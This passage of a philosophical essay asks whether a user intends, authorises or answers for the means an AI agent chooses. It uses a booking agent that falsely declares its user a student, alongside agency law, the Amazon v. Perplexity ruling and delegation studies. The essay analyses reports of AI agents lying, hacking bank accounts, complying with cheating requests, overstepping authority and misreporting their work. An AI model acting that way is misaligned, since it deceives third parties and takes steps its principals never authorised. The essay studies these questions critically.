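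A defender of the own action condition might say that Núñez intends only to do what he can to get his friends to come. Núñez answers with the case of a general who orders his troops to march south tomorrow and is certain they will obey. By the afternoon there is nothing left for him to do, so he no longer intends to do anything to make them march. Yet if a lieutenant asked whether he intended that the troops march south, the general would say yes. It would also be irrational for him to decide to cut their provisions if he believed this would stop them. It wouldn't be irrational in the same way if he merely hoped they would march.

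The defender could still say that the general intends to keep monitoring the march and to step in if necessary. Núñez replies that the general is thinking about his troops and doesn't need to manage his own mind. Being ready to step in is part of having the march as a goal, not a further goal.

Once Ana has given her instruction and gone into her meetings, she is in much the same position as the general. She has nothing left to do about the ticket. But if she decided to cancel a card, knowing that the agent couldn't buy a ticket without it, her intentions would conflict. So she seems to intend that the agent buy a ticket.

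The lie is different. Suppose the airline lets customers block any fare they aren't eligible for, and Ana considers switching this on. The block would stop the agent from getting the student fare, but it wouldn't conflict with any of her intentions, since two honest options would still be available.

Núñez is content for other philosophers to reserve the word "intention" for a person's own actions and to call the state he describes a "practical commitment", as long as they accept that it works like an intention and is open to the same rational criticism. This makes the own action condition less important for Ana's case than it first appeared. If the condition is true, she can't intend that the agent lie, but she could still be practically committed to its lying, and we would still have to find out whether she was.

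### Control and settling

The control condition can't require complete control, since people intend to take trains without controlling whether the train comes. Núñez considers a more reasonable version, on which a person can intend something only if she believes that if she intended it, it would happen at least partly for that reason. He rejects this too, arguing that someone can intend to beat a much stronger chess player, if winning matters enough to her, without believing that she would win if she intended to. Núñez admits that cognitivists who think intending involves expecting success won't accept the example.

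He does accept a weaker limit. A person can't intend something she believes she can't make more or less likely. Nobody can intend that it be sunny today, because such an intention would have nothing to guide.

Even this weak limit makes timing important in delegation. While the agent is still searching, Ana can make the lie less likely by calling the agent off, or more likely by telling it to hurry before the student fares sell out. If she first hears about the lie an hour after the agent has told it, she can no longer intend that the agent tell it. She could be pleased or horrified, and she could form a new intention, such as that the airline not find out.

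Velleman is the main defender of the settle condition. He thinks that a person's intentions resolve questions that are up to that person. This raises a puzzle about doing things together, because it seems that I can't settle whether we will go for a walk if you also have a say in it.

Bratman nevertheless thinks that people who act together each intend *that we* do so. Two people share an intention to go on holiday only if each intends that both their intentions lead them to go, through subplans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. His answer to the puzzle is that I can settle that we will go if I have good reason to predict that you will intend it too if I do. In his simpler example, I intend that a stranger tell me the time. I carry this out by asking, and I can count on an answer because people usually give one.

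Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, isn't satisfied with this kind of answer. He imagines arranging lunch and a film with a friend, and leaving a gap between the two events because he predicts that the friend will then join a nearby demonstration. The friend does join, but this doesn't look like something they set out to do together. Roth accepts that Bratman's own version is subtler, but he argues that even this version prevents me from seeing you as settling the matter as I do, because I would have to predict my own intention while still forming it in order to rely on yours.

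Roth's objections are about partners who are supposed to have an equal say. Ana doesn't need to give her agent an equal say in whether she goes to Lisbon, so asking it for a ticket is more like asking a stranger for the time. If she is confident that it will do as she asks, she can take her instruction to settle that it will buy a ticket. But her confidence is about the purchase, and when she gives the instruction, she has no reason to think that she is settling what the agent will tell the airline about her.

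Treating Ana and the agent as partners wouldn't give us any more reason to say that she intended the lie. On Bratman's account, each partner intends that they succeed through subplans that fit together. Two people don't yet share an intention to go on holiday together if they both know that one wants to spend it at parties and the other wants early-morning walks. If Ana also intends to deal honestly with companies, a subplan of lying to the airline doesn't fit with hers, so it isn't part of what she intends them to do together.

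### Acting on another person's intention

Roth's own solution is that one person can act directly on another's intention. Suppose it is your birthday and I let you choose where we eat. You decide on an Indian restaurant, and we go there. Your decision settles where we eat, which a mere suggestion would not do. Your intention guides me as my own earlier decisions do, but only if I take it over and keep it. I can still revise it if I learn that the restaurant is closed, or that you ignored my interests when you chose.

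Roth adds that the person who takes over an intention can also act for the reasons behind it. He describes driving to a conference in an unfamiliar city with a guide who knows the route. The guide tells him to turn left, in order to get onto Dunedin and from there to High Street. The driver hasn't thought about any of this, but Roth says he turns left for those reasons. The driver isn't just obeying, since he would ask questions if the road signs pointed the other way.

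An agent that buys Ana a ticket could be acting on her intention in something like this sense. But she passed on an intention to be in Lisbon on time and within her budget. She didn't pass on an intention to lie, so the agent can't have taken one over from her.

Roth does allow that two people can each settle something for the other, as when one sets a goal and the other chooses the means. Suppose the agent tells Ana to leave for the airport at five because of roadworks, and she does. Like the driver, she then acts on a decision she didn't make, for reasons she didn't work out herself. But she never acts on the agent's decision to lie. Roth also says that a person may not be entitled to someone else's reasons if she would never endorse them, and Ana might never endorse saving money by lying.

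Another idea is vicarious action. A person acts vicariously when she does something in response to a demand from someone who knew it was likely to succeed. We can then explain her action by that person's purposes as well as her own. Story, in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, goes further and denies that the boundaries between agents are always clear. When your intentions and reasons guide what I do, some of my actions are attributable to you as well as to me.

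If these accounts apply to software, buying a ticket is the sort of action they would attribute to Ana, since she asked for it and expected to get it. The fact that the agent lied to get what she had asked for isn't enough to show that they cover the lie as well. Her purpose helps explain the lie, and it is natural to say that the agent lied *for* her, but explaining a step by a person's purpose doesn't show that she intended it. If a manager sets a sales target and a salesman bribes a customer to meet it, the target helps explain the bribe, but the manager may not have intended any bribery.

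### Does the AI agent need intentions of its own?

On Roth's account, the second party has to take over the first party's intention and keep it. Vicarious action also needs someone who can respond to a demand by acting. Ferrero says that when we intend what another person does, we intend that they form their own intention and carry it out.

It isn't clear that AI agents meet this standard. Ferrero describes a simpler state, "aiming", which involves setting oneself in motion, representing a goal, adjusting to setbacks, taking advantage of opportunities, and responding to circumstances flexibly rather than by reflex. An agent that finds the direct flight too expensive and looks for another route does something similar. Intentions in Ferrero's sense must also meet rational demands for stability and consistency, and it is harder to say whether those demands apply to software.

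On Núñez's argument, however, Ana can intend that the agent tick a box on a form whether or not the agent intends anything. His account concerns how the person who has the intention is disposed to think and act. Spoons have no intentions, but in one of his examples, borrowed from Bruce Vermazen, a host intends that the spoons be in the teacups.

### Tool or proxy?

John Searle's work suggests one way to distinguish using a tool from acting through somebody else. The distinction matters here because people often describe software as a tool, which might suggest that Ana does whatever her software does. Searle imagines that, unknown to me, another person makes my arm go up whenever I try to raise it. Searle says that raising the arm is then the other person's action. If I know about the arrangement, my action is getting him to raise it.

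Blomberg thinks this doesn't hold as a general rule. Gavrilo Princip struck a blow against Austria by shooting Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and striking that blow was his own action even though its effects depended on many other people's decisions. But Blomberg finds the rule more plausible for basic actions, which a person doesn't do by doing something else.

A person's basic actions can reach beyond their body when they use a tool. A blind man who is used to his cane taps the ground with its tip. He doesn't think about moving his wrist to move the cane, as he might have done on the first day. Blomberg argues that the man's intention is therefore directly about what the cane does. He thinks the same can even happen between people, as when two skilled ice skaters perform a lift and each one's intention covers the whole move.

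No amount of practice with an AI agent would make a user's intention cover a choice she doesn't know about, even though with daily use she may similarly come to feel that she is simply booking a flight. The blind man decides where to put the cane, and both skaters know which lift they are doing, but Ana doesn't know which fare her agent is choosing.

A proxy acts in someone else's place and has some freedom to decide how. Both comparisons fit parts of Ana's case, but neither implies that she intends the lie.

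| | If the agent is a tool | If the agent is a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells the airline that Ana is a student? | Ana, using software | The agent, on Ana's behalf |
| Does the own action condition prevent her from intending it? | No | Yes, if the condition is true |
| What would it take for her to intend it? | She uses the software in order to make the false claim | She has the agent's making the claim as a goal |
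| Does she intend it in the original story? | No | No |

Even if the agent is a tool, people can do things with tools without intending to. Someone who runs a badly written script and deletes the wrong folder has deleted it herself, but not on purpose.

### Does Ana intend the Madrid connection?

We can also use Núñez's three dispositions to test whether a user intends a step her agent has chosen. Suppose this time the agent reserves the €310 flight via Madrid, which involves no deception, and will pay for it tonight.

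In one version, Ana gets a message saying only that she will arrive at 16:40. She doesn't know about the connection, so she isn't keeping track of it. If the agent switched to the coach and train, she would do nothing to stop it. She intends to get to Lisbon but has no intention about Madrid.

In another version, Ana reads the itinerary, sees a three-hour wait in Madrid and packs a long book. Planning around the connection doesn't show that she intends it, because people also plan around the weather, which they don't intend. In *Reply to Ferrero*, Ludwig makes a related point about conditional intentions (intentions to do something *if* a certain condition holds). He argues that the conditions that make an intention reasonable aren't part of what the person intends. A politician may decide to run for office because she thinks the incumbent won't, but this gives her no reason to make sure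 that the incumbent stays out. Similarly, Ana may expect the wait and pack for it without being committed to it, so she could still accept a better route if the agent found one.

In a third version, she arranges to meet an old friend at Madrid airport. She checks that the reservation is still there and tells the agent to look for a later onward flight if the first one is delayed. When the direct flight drops to €390, she turns it down because taking it would mean missing her friend. She tracks the connection, adjusts to changes and rules out what would prevent it, so she now intends to travel via Madrid, even though the agent chose the route. She also intends that the agent pay for the reservation tonight.

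The same test applies to the student fare. Suppose Ana expects her agent to claim the discount and says nothing, then sees that it is about to book the flight via Madrid instead. If she would tell it to go back and claim the discount, that is good evidence she intended the lie. If she would be just as happy with Madrid, she probably only expected it.

The test is better at showing that someone has an intention than that she lacks one. The man who passes his enemy the nuts and the user who turns off approvals so that an AI agent will lie both intend the result, even though they may do nothing further to bring it about and so fail the test.

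In the original story, Ana does nothing in order to get the lie told, and she isn't disposed to counter anything that might prevent it. She could have intended the lie if she had known about it in time, but she didn't. The same will be true of most small steps that agents take while nobody is watching.

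## What else could make an AI agent's means the user's own?

Ana never intended the lie, but the airline still has a booking in her name at a student fare. If it finds out about the lie, it will contact her, and saying she didn't intend it may not settle the matter.

A step can be someone's own even if they didn't intend it. Suppose a man hires a caterer for a dinner party and leaves the menu to her. She buys sea bass, which he would never have thought of, but he has to pay for it because he gave her the job of buying food. She also opens some of his best wine without asking. He notices, is glad and tells her to pour more, so he has little ground to complain later. Then her van scrapes a neighbour's wall in the lane where he told her to park. If he knew the lane was too narrow, the neighbour has a complaint against him as well as her.

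The host authorised the fish, accepted the wine and is partly responsible for the wall. He didn't intend any of these things when they happened, and means-end coherence didn't require him to.

### What an instruction authorises

Agency law deals with people (agents) who act for others (principals). Its best-known summary in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often follow although it isn't a statute. Section 2.02, as Open Casebook's *Agency* sets it out, authorises an agent to do what the principal's words or conduct specify or imply. It also authorises "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In both cases, the agent's authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes and objectives when deciding what to do.

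An agent's authority to take steps that the principal didn't mention is called implied authority. In Open Casebook's example, someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. In a harder case, Anne is the business manager of Pat, a photographer. She may endorse and deposit cheques, but understands that she may not make any other agreements for Pat. A magazine then sends a cheque with a line on the back saying that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. Pat told Anne to endorse cheques, but under section 2.02 she has no authority to give up Pat's claims, because she doesn't understand her job to include that.

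Implied authority differs from means-end coherence at almost every point.

| | Means-end coherence | Implied authority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view matters? | The person who has the end | The agent, if the agent's understanding is reasonable |
| Which steps does it cover? | Those she believes her end depends on | Necessary steps and incidental ones |
| Must she have thought of the step? | Yes | No |
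| Must she believe that it depends on her intending it? | Yes | No |
| What follows? | She must intend the step or change her end or beliefs | The agent may take the step on her behalf |

If Ana had hired a human travel agent, he would have had authority to book the flight via Madrid, accept the airline's baggage rules and type in her passport number, even if she had never thought about any of this.

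The travel agent would not have had authority to tell the lie. It wasn't necessary, since he had honest alternatives. Even if it was incidental to buying a cheap ticket, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also requires an agent to reasonably believe that the principal wishes him to act as he does. Few customers who set a price limit want the travel agent to pass them off as students.

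It would make little difference if the honest routes had sold out. The lie would then be necessary for getting Ana to Lisbon on time for under €400, so section 2.02 might seem to allow it. But the travel agent has to act on a reasonable understanding of what Ana wants. A sensible agent would assume that she wanted a ticket bought honestly for under €400, see that none was available, and ring her.

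But Ana's past behaviour could widen his authority. Under section 2.02, his interpretation is reasonable if it matches what he knows she means. If she had thanked him twice for passing her off as a student, "get me a cheap ticket" might well include doing it again. The lie would then be authorised even if she hadn't thought of it this time. He could still refuse, because an agent's duty to follow instructions covers only lawful ones.

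The law has a practical reason to hold people responsible for steps they never considered. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through others while ensuring that they bear the consequences of that choice. This argument is about who should bear those consequences, and it doesn't imply that the principal intended each step.

### How the law treats software

Ana's agent is software, and the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, explicitly rules out computer programs as agents, even when they serve as intermediaries. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, takes the same view of AI agents in a 2026 article. According to Mik (2026), *A Warning on Agentic AI*, she regards them as instruments that a developer creates and a user deploys. AI agents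 have no legal capacity and couldn't pay for losses they caused, which a legal agent may have to do.

Kolt (2026) uses agency law more, to identify problems with AI agents' loyalty and discretion, but notes the limits of the usual solutions. This is compatible with DeMott's view. Section 2.02 can be a good guide to what Ana's instruction covered even though her software isn't legally her agent.

The law generally treats principals as knowing important facts that their agents know, as DeMott also discusses. If it treated the AI as Ana's legal agent, she might, oddly, count as knowing about the lie while she sat in a meeting, unaware of it. That could be a fair way to protect the airline, but it wouldn't give her a belief about the lie, so it couldn't make her incoherent.

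If software can't be a legal agent, the law needs another way to connect its actions with a person. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and this one covers only making and carrying out contracts.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties to the contract have agreed on another procedure. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user's state of mind doesn't matter, and an action can be attributed to her even if she didn't know about the individual operation or expect the result. The guide counts statements and declarations as actions, so the claim that Ana was a student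 would be attributed to Ana.

But this is a very limited kind of ownership. According to the guide, attribution identifies the person "behind" an output and doesn't settle who is liable for it. Whether Ana owes money or has committed fraud depends on other laws, some of which may require knowledge or intention. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule about users' states of mind. One suggestion was to infer them from how a system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. In the end, UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

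Article 8, which is optional, would prevent the airline from relying on the declaration if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. This could help a user whose agent offered €29,000 for a €290 seat. It wouldn't help Ana, because a false claim to be a student looks the same to the airline as a true one.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

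An American court recently decided a case about who acts when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. According to ZwillGen, Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

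In March 2026, a lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers.

The users had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, so they presumably knew that it would access the site. The ruling therefore doesn't show that everything an agent does belongs to its user, including steps that she didn't choose. One of Amazon's other complaints is closer to Ana's case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Users may well not have known that,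 and a ruling about who accessed the computers doesn't settle who concealed anything.

The court also limited its decision to access under this law and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case.

A Canadian tribunal had taken a similar approach in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, where it treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. Mik uses this case to question DeMott's suggestion that courts could borrow the idea of *apparent* authority, which protects outsiders when something the principal did leads them to reasonably believe that an agent has authority. Mik replies that outsiders may not see an agent and a principal. This seems right about Ana's airline, which received a form with her details and had no reason to think that anyone else had filled it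 in.

### Accepting a step afterwards

People can also take on a step after someone else has carried it out. The legal version of this is ratification. Under the Restatement's definition, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, a person ratifies another's earlier act by affirming it, and the act then has the same effect as if an authorised agent had done it. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, the principal must make "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act while knowing all the relevant events.

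The knowledge requirement matters a lot for AI agents, because users often approve only a summary of what the agent did. If the agent writes "Booked, arriving 16:40" and Ana replies "Perfect, thanks", she has approved the flight and its arrival time, but not the agent's lie that she is a student, because she doesn't know about it. If the message also says that the agent declared her to be a student, the same reply is much more incriminating.

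The legal doctrine of ratification may not apply to Ana. In a case about an unauthorised text message advertisement, the Ninth Circuit held that the defendants couldn't ratify the message because the sender wasn't acting as their agent. Ana's software isn't a legal agent either. But acceptance is also an ordinary idea, and a friend could reasonably ask Ana whether she was happy to keep the ticket.

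Suppose she reads about the lie on Monday night. She could respond in several ways:

- She tells the airline and pays the €140 difference between the student fare and the ordinary fare.
- The airline's office is closed and she can't miss her brother's wedding, so she takes the flight and emails the airline, offering to pay the difference.
- She could easily pay, but she decides to keep the €140 and says nothing.

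Ana packs a suitcase and flies to Lisbon in all of these versions, but she accepts the lie only in the last. So planning around a step doesn't show that she accepts it, just as it doesn't show that she intends it. She accepts the lie when she knows about it, could reasonably undo its effects, and chooses to keep what it got her. It would be hard for her to accept the cheap fare while disowning the lie, since keeping the fare means leaving the airline deceived.

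In law, ratification makes an act count as authorised from the start. Intentions aren't retroactive, so on Monday night Ana can only form new ones. If she intends to keep the €140 and believes she will keep it only if she intends to stay silent, she must now intend to stay silent or change her plan. By accepting a step she never intended, she has given herself a reason to look for further deceptions, or at least a plan that may need them.

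### Blomberg on blame for another person's action

Authority and acceptance both involve some kind of approval, but people can be responsible for things they never approved. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) uses two imaginary killings to defend a strong claim about such responsibility.

Blomberg compares two cases. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, though Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, thinking there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone, and does. In the other, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be just as much to blame for the killing in both cases. Omar can be fully to blame too, because blame isn't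 a fixed amount that they have to divide.

The argument starts from how little anyone directly controls. Stringer controls only the movement of his finger when he shoots, and only his mouth when he talks to Omar. The rest depends on the gun and the bullet in the first case and on Omar in the second. According to Blomberg, someone who is responsible for an action is also responsible for its result if he intended and foresaw that the action would cause that result, and the action caused it in roughly the way he expected. That principle applies to both cases.

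Some philosophers require a closer connection. Blomberg discusses two such views. On one, Stringer must have authorised Omar to act on his behalf. On the other, which Story defends, Omar must be acting directly on Stringer's intention. Omar's case meets neither condition, because he is taking revenge for his own reasons. If Blomberg is right, responsibility for another's action doesn't depend on authority.

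One might object that Stringer's influence is too fragile. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home, so Omar's intention seems a more reliable cause of the death. Blomberg replies that some people are very predictable, and that agreements and chains of command make people more so. Fragility also doesn't excuse Stringer, since a murderer who uses a complicated machine that could easily have failed is still responsible when it works.

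Blomberg's view is helpful for AI agents because it applies whether they are more like guns or more like Omar. If Ana wanted to deceive the airline and instructed her agent because she knew it would lie, she could be fully to blame for the deception either way. Unlike a gun, though, Omar shares responsibility for what he does.

The same view explains why Ana isn't to blame in the original story. Suppose Omar kills Mouzone in an especially brutal way, which Stringer had no reason to expect. Stringer is to blame for the killing, but Blomberg says the brutality doesn't reflect Stringer's ill will. The lie reflects even less on Ana, since she had no reason to expect it and what she asked for was innocent.

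### Foreseen harm and careless instructions

Stringer intends Mouzone's death, but Blomberg's principle doesn't imply that people are responsible *only* for what they intend. Blomberg adapted the principle from one by Carolina Sartorio that requires foresight but not intention. The case of the dentist shows why a weaker condition is plausible. She foresees the pain without intending it, but if she skips the anaesthetic to save time, she can't defend herself by saying that she only intended to remove the tooth. She has to justify the pain, perhaps by showing that it was unavoidable.

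Ana is in a similar position if she expects her agent to lie but doesn't care whether it does. She probably doesn't intend the lie, but she foresees that her instruction will cause it. On Blomberg's account, a wrong action can be blameworthy because it shows indifference, even without ill will. Ana could have prevented the lie by adding "no student fares", and not bothering to do so shows indifference to the airline.

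People can also be to blame for results that they didn't foresee but should have. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can be to blame for it, though less than fully. In one example, from Holly Smith, a doctor fails to tell a colleague about a recent finding that the usual treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment, and it harms an infant. Smith holds the doctor responsible for the harm, and Blomberg adds that the doctor is to blame for the colleague's use of the treatment.

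An instruction to an AI agent can leave out something important in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people in organisations sometimes make under-specified requests because they misjudge what the other person knows, and that something similar may happen with AI. Still, not mentioning honesty isn't always careless. People don't normally tell a human travel agent not to commit fraud. If Ana's agent had no history of lying and she had no other warning, she could reasonably assume that it would be honest too. If it had claimed a pensioner's discount for her last month, she should have told it not to lie. It would also be careless to write "under €400, whatever it takes" to an agent that was likely to take her literally.

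Ana would have been careless in how she gave the instruction. Philosophers explain a drunk driver's guilt similarly. He may no longer be in control when he hits someone, but we can trace his blame back to his decision to drink before driving. Likewise, Ana can't stop the lie while she is in a meeting and unaware of it, but she could have given a better instruction that morning.

The user's carelessness doesn't excuse the developer. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework for harms that an AI agent causes in a way the user didn't fully choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee. Drawing on Bratman's theory of planning, it distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and "autonomous drift". It keeps the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings for pure tools, but for collaborative planning it uses the test for independent contractors, which depends on how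 much control the person who hired them kept. Ana chose the destination, deadline and budget but kept little control over the booking. If the developer knew that its agent tended to invent discounts, it seems much more responsible for the lie than she is.

### What Ana has to answer for

Being answerable for a step can mean having to put it right or deserving blame for it, and often only one of these applies. The table applies all this to the student declaration, treating authority as if the AI agent were a human agent.

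| What happens | Did she intend the lie? | Did she authorise it? | Did she accept it? | Is she answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has no reason to expect it and never hears about it | No | No | No | She may owe €140, but she isn't to blame |
| She expects it, doesn't care and says nothing | Probably not | Possibly, if she welcomed it before | Not yet | Yes, for her indifference |
| She learns about it later and chooses to keep the money | No | No | Yes | Yes, for leaving the airline deceived |
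| The agent asks and she approves | Yes, if people can intend others' actions | Yes | Yes, in advance | Yes, fully |

If Ana has to pay the airline €140, that doesn't show that she intended the lie. She got a seat for less than she should have paid, and it may be fairer for her to make up the difference than for the airline to lose it. Similarly, under the Restatement, employers can be liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the company may have to pay even though it didn't intend the collision.

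Although Ana didn't intend the lie, she may still have something to answer for. If lack of intent cleared users of all responsibility, they could protect themselves by giving vague instructions and never asking how their agents saved them money. The Model Law rejects a related excuse. Under article 10, a party generally can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule just because it used an automated system. Morally, a user who avoids finding out what her agent does because she suspects she wouldn't like it is more to blame than one who had no reason to ask.

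## How do people instruct and judge AI agents that choose the means?

Researchers have used experiments to study whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine, and whom people blame when an AI picks a bad means. Others have studied what users complain about after delegating and how often agents cheat. Almost none of these studies directly examine whether a user intended the agent's step, so the results are only indirect evidence about ownership.

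### Asking for profit without asking for a lie

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Each participant privately saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one US cent for each point reported. Someone who rolled a two and reported a six earned four extra cents.

Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it.

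| Method | What the person did | Honest (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Chose which number the machine should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of examples, which were accurate, sometimes too high, or always six | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

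The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801, who could choose between using the machine and reporting for themselves. Those who used the machine were about as honest as the people in the first study.

The researchers had predicted less honesty with the training data and the dial. They reasoned that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and can avoid it more easily if they never have to spell out the lie. But they hadn't expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't pretend that the lie came from the machine. So people cheated more through a machine even when they had to specify exactly what it would do.

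It is less clear that deniability explains the rest of the drop. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. A dial marked "maximize profit" presents profit as an approved option, so some people may have taken the label as permission. Relabelling the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results, but people could have taken those labels as permission too.

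People usually instruct agents like Ana's in ordinary sentences, so the third study had 390 people write instructions for the die task, both for a human and for a machine. By their own account, about 25% asked for cheating, which is close to the figure for written rules and far below the roughly 85% who cheated with the dial. They could have written "make me as much as you can", which is as vague as anything on the dial, but most asked for honest reports. The dial result is therefore weak evidence of how often people will use a chat window to get a machine to cheat.

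Independent readers thought that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating. They disagreed with the writers mainly about partial cheating, which the readers found in 25% of instructions and the writers in 10%. Perhaps some writers didn't want to admit what they had meant, or perhaps the readers were too suspicious. If the writers were candid, they know better than the readers what they intended. But the readers' opinion matters more for deciding what the instructions authorised, because that depends on how someone would reasonably read them.

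In the die task, people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a fourth study, participants had to declare income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans, wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of the income on average and a human to declare 85.0%.

Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) obeyed about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Newer models have replaced all four, so their compliance rates are now mainly of historical interest.

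### What someone who turns the dial intends

Ana's agent could have got her to Lisbon honestly. But the people with the dial couldn't make extra money honestly, because the dice had already landed and their pay depended only on the numbers reported. Someone who understood this and wanted more than the honest amount would have believed that her end depended on false reports, and that the machine would make them only if she moved the dial away from accuracy.

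Both of Broome's belief conditions therefore seem to hold, at least for moving the dial. Since moving the dial has no other purpose, it's hard to see how she could intend to move it without wanting the false reports as her way of getting the money. She is in much the same position as Ana when the agent asks her to approve the lie.

This assumes that the participants had these beliefs. When Köbis and colleagues showed the training data to a separate group, the most common predictions of the machine's behaviour were accurate. That is good evidence that people who picked the "always six" examples knew how the machine would behave. But someone who set the dial one notch towards profit may have had no view about whether the machine would misreport any rolls, or which ones.

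So many people will ask for a result that they can get only by cheating, as long as they don't have to describe the cheating. This doesn't show that people who ask for a cheap flight are doing the same thing. For the experiment to resemble Ana's case, there would also have to be an honest way to earn the bonus, so that setting the dial to profit didn't determine which way the machine would use.

### Whom people blame for a hacked bank

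In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants in Britain and the United States about Henry Brown, who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each caused the losses, how much each was to blame and how far each could have foreseen the outcome.

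Other participants read that Brown had told the AI to get the money by hacking. In a further study, an AI instructed a human instead. The table gives the average blame scores.

| Who gave the instruction | What it asked for | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Money | 49.7 | 73.7 (AI) |
| Human | Money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 (AI) |
| AI | Money | About 26 | About 94 (human) |
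| AI | Money by hacking | About 57 | About 87 (human) |

People put more blame on whichever one chose the means, Brown or the AI. But they still blamed Brown when he left the choice to the AI, giving him a score of almost 50.

The two human-led versions differ in more than whether Brown specifies hacking. Only the version in which he does calls him "malicious", while the other stresses that he didn't ask for any crime and that the AI took the initiative. Some of the 37-point difference in his blame may come from this wording. Carro and Lagnado also report recruiting 159 people for this study, but the three groups they analysed add up to 162. An error of that size couldn't produce differences this large, and the data are public.

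The third group read a version in which Brown gives no instruction. He mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides on its own to get rich and hacks the bank. His average blame was 49.4, almost the same as the 49.7 he received when he had told the AI to make money. If the 49.7 measured his responsibility for giving the goal, blame should have fallen when he gave none. Perhaps participants thought he should have been more careful about what he told the AI, or many chose a score near the middle because they weren't sure.

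The role swap suggests another reason for caution, which is that part of Brown's blame may reflect his being the human in the story. A human who decided to hack the bank got about 94 points of blame, compared with 73.7 for an AI that did the same, and an AI that only set the goal got about half of Brown's score. None of the studies had humans in both roles, so they don't show whether people judge Brown as they would judge a manager who said the same thing to an employee.

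Brown's scores also fell when the story mentioned a developer who had skipped security tests, even though this version added that Brown had left the AI unsupervised, which if anything should count against him. Participants thought the developer caused the losses about as much as the AI did, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's average blame score was then 28.2. His instruction and what he knew and wanted were unchanged. What he intended and what he authorised can't depend on how many parts of the software the story mentions, so the blame scores aren't a reliable guide to either.

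Nobody asked participants whether Brown intended the hacking. In an initial study with 50 people, 26% of the written explanations mentioned intention or foresight, so opinions about what he intended may well have influenced the scores. But someone could give him 50 points for carelessness while being certain that he never intended a crime. No version has Brown keeping his request vague because he hopes the AI will hack a bank, so the studies don't show how people would judge that.

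### When users object to the means

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied users' complaints. They define a delegation failure as a case where an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out the task, excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. In 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents, they found 4,367 that described at least one such failure. They sorted the failures into 23 kinds, such as overstepping authority, misreporting what the agent had done, and using up money or time without making progress.

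People who leave the means open, then, often still have expectations about them, as agency law assumes.

But we can't tell from the posts how often agents fail, and the researchers don't claim to. People tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, and the researchers set the classifier that searched the posts to avoid false alarms, so it missed about a third of the failures in a test sample. The posts are also biased in a way that matters for ownership, because users complain about steps they dislike. If an agent lied to an airline and saved its user €140, a delighted user would have little reason to complain on Reddit, and a user who never found out about the lie couldn't complain about it.

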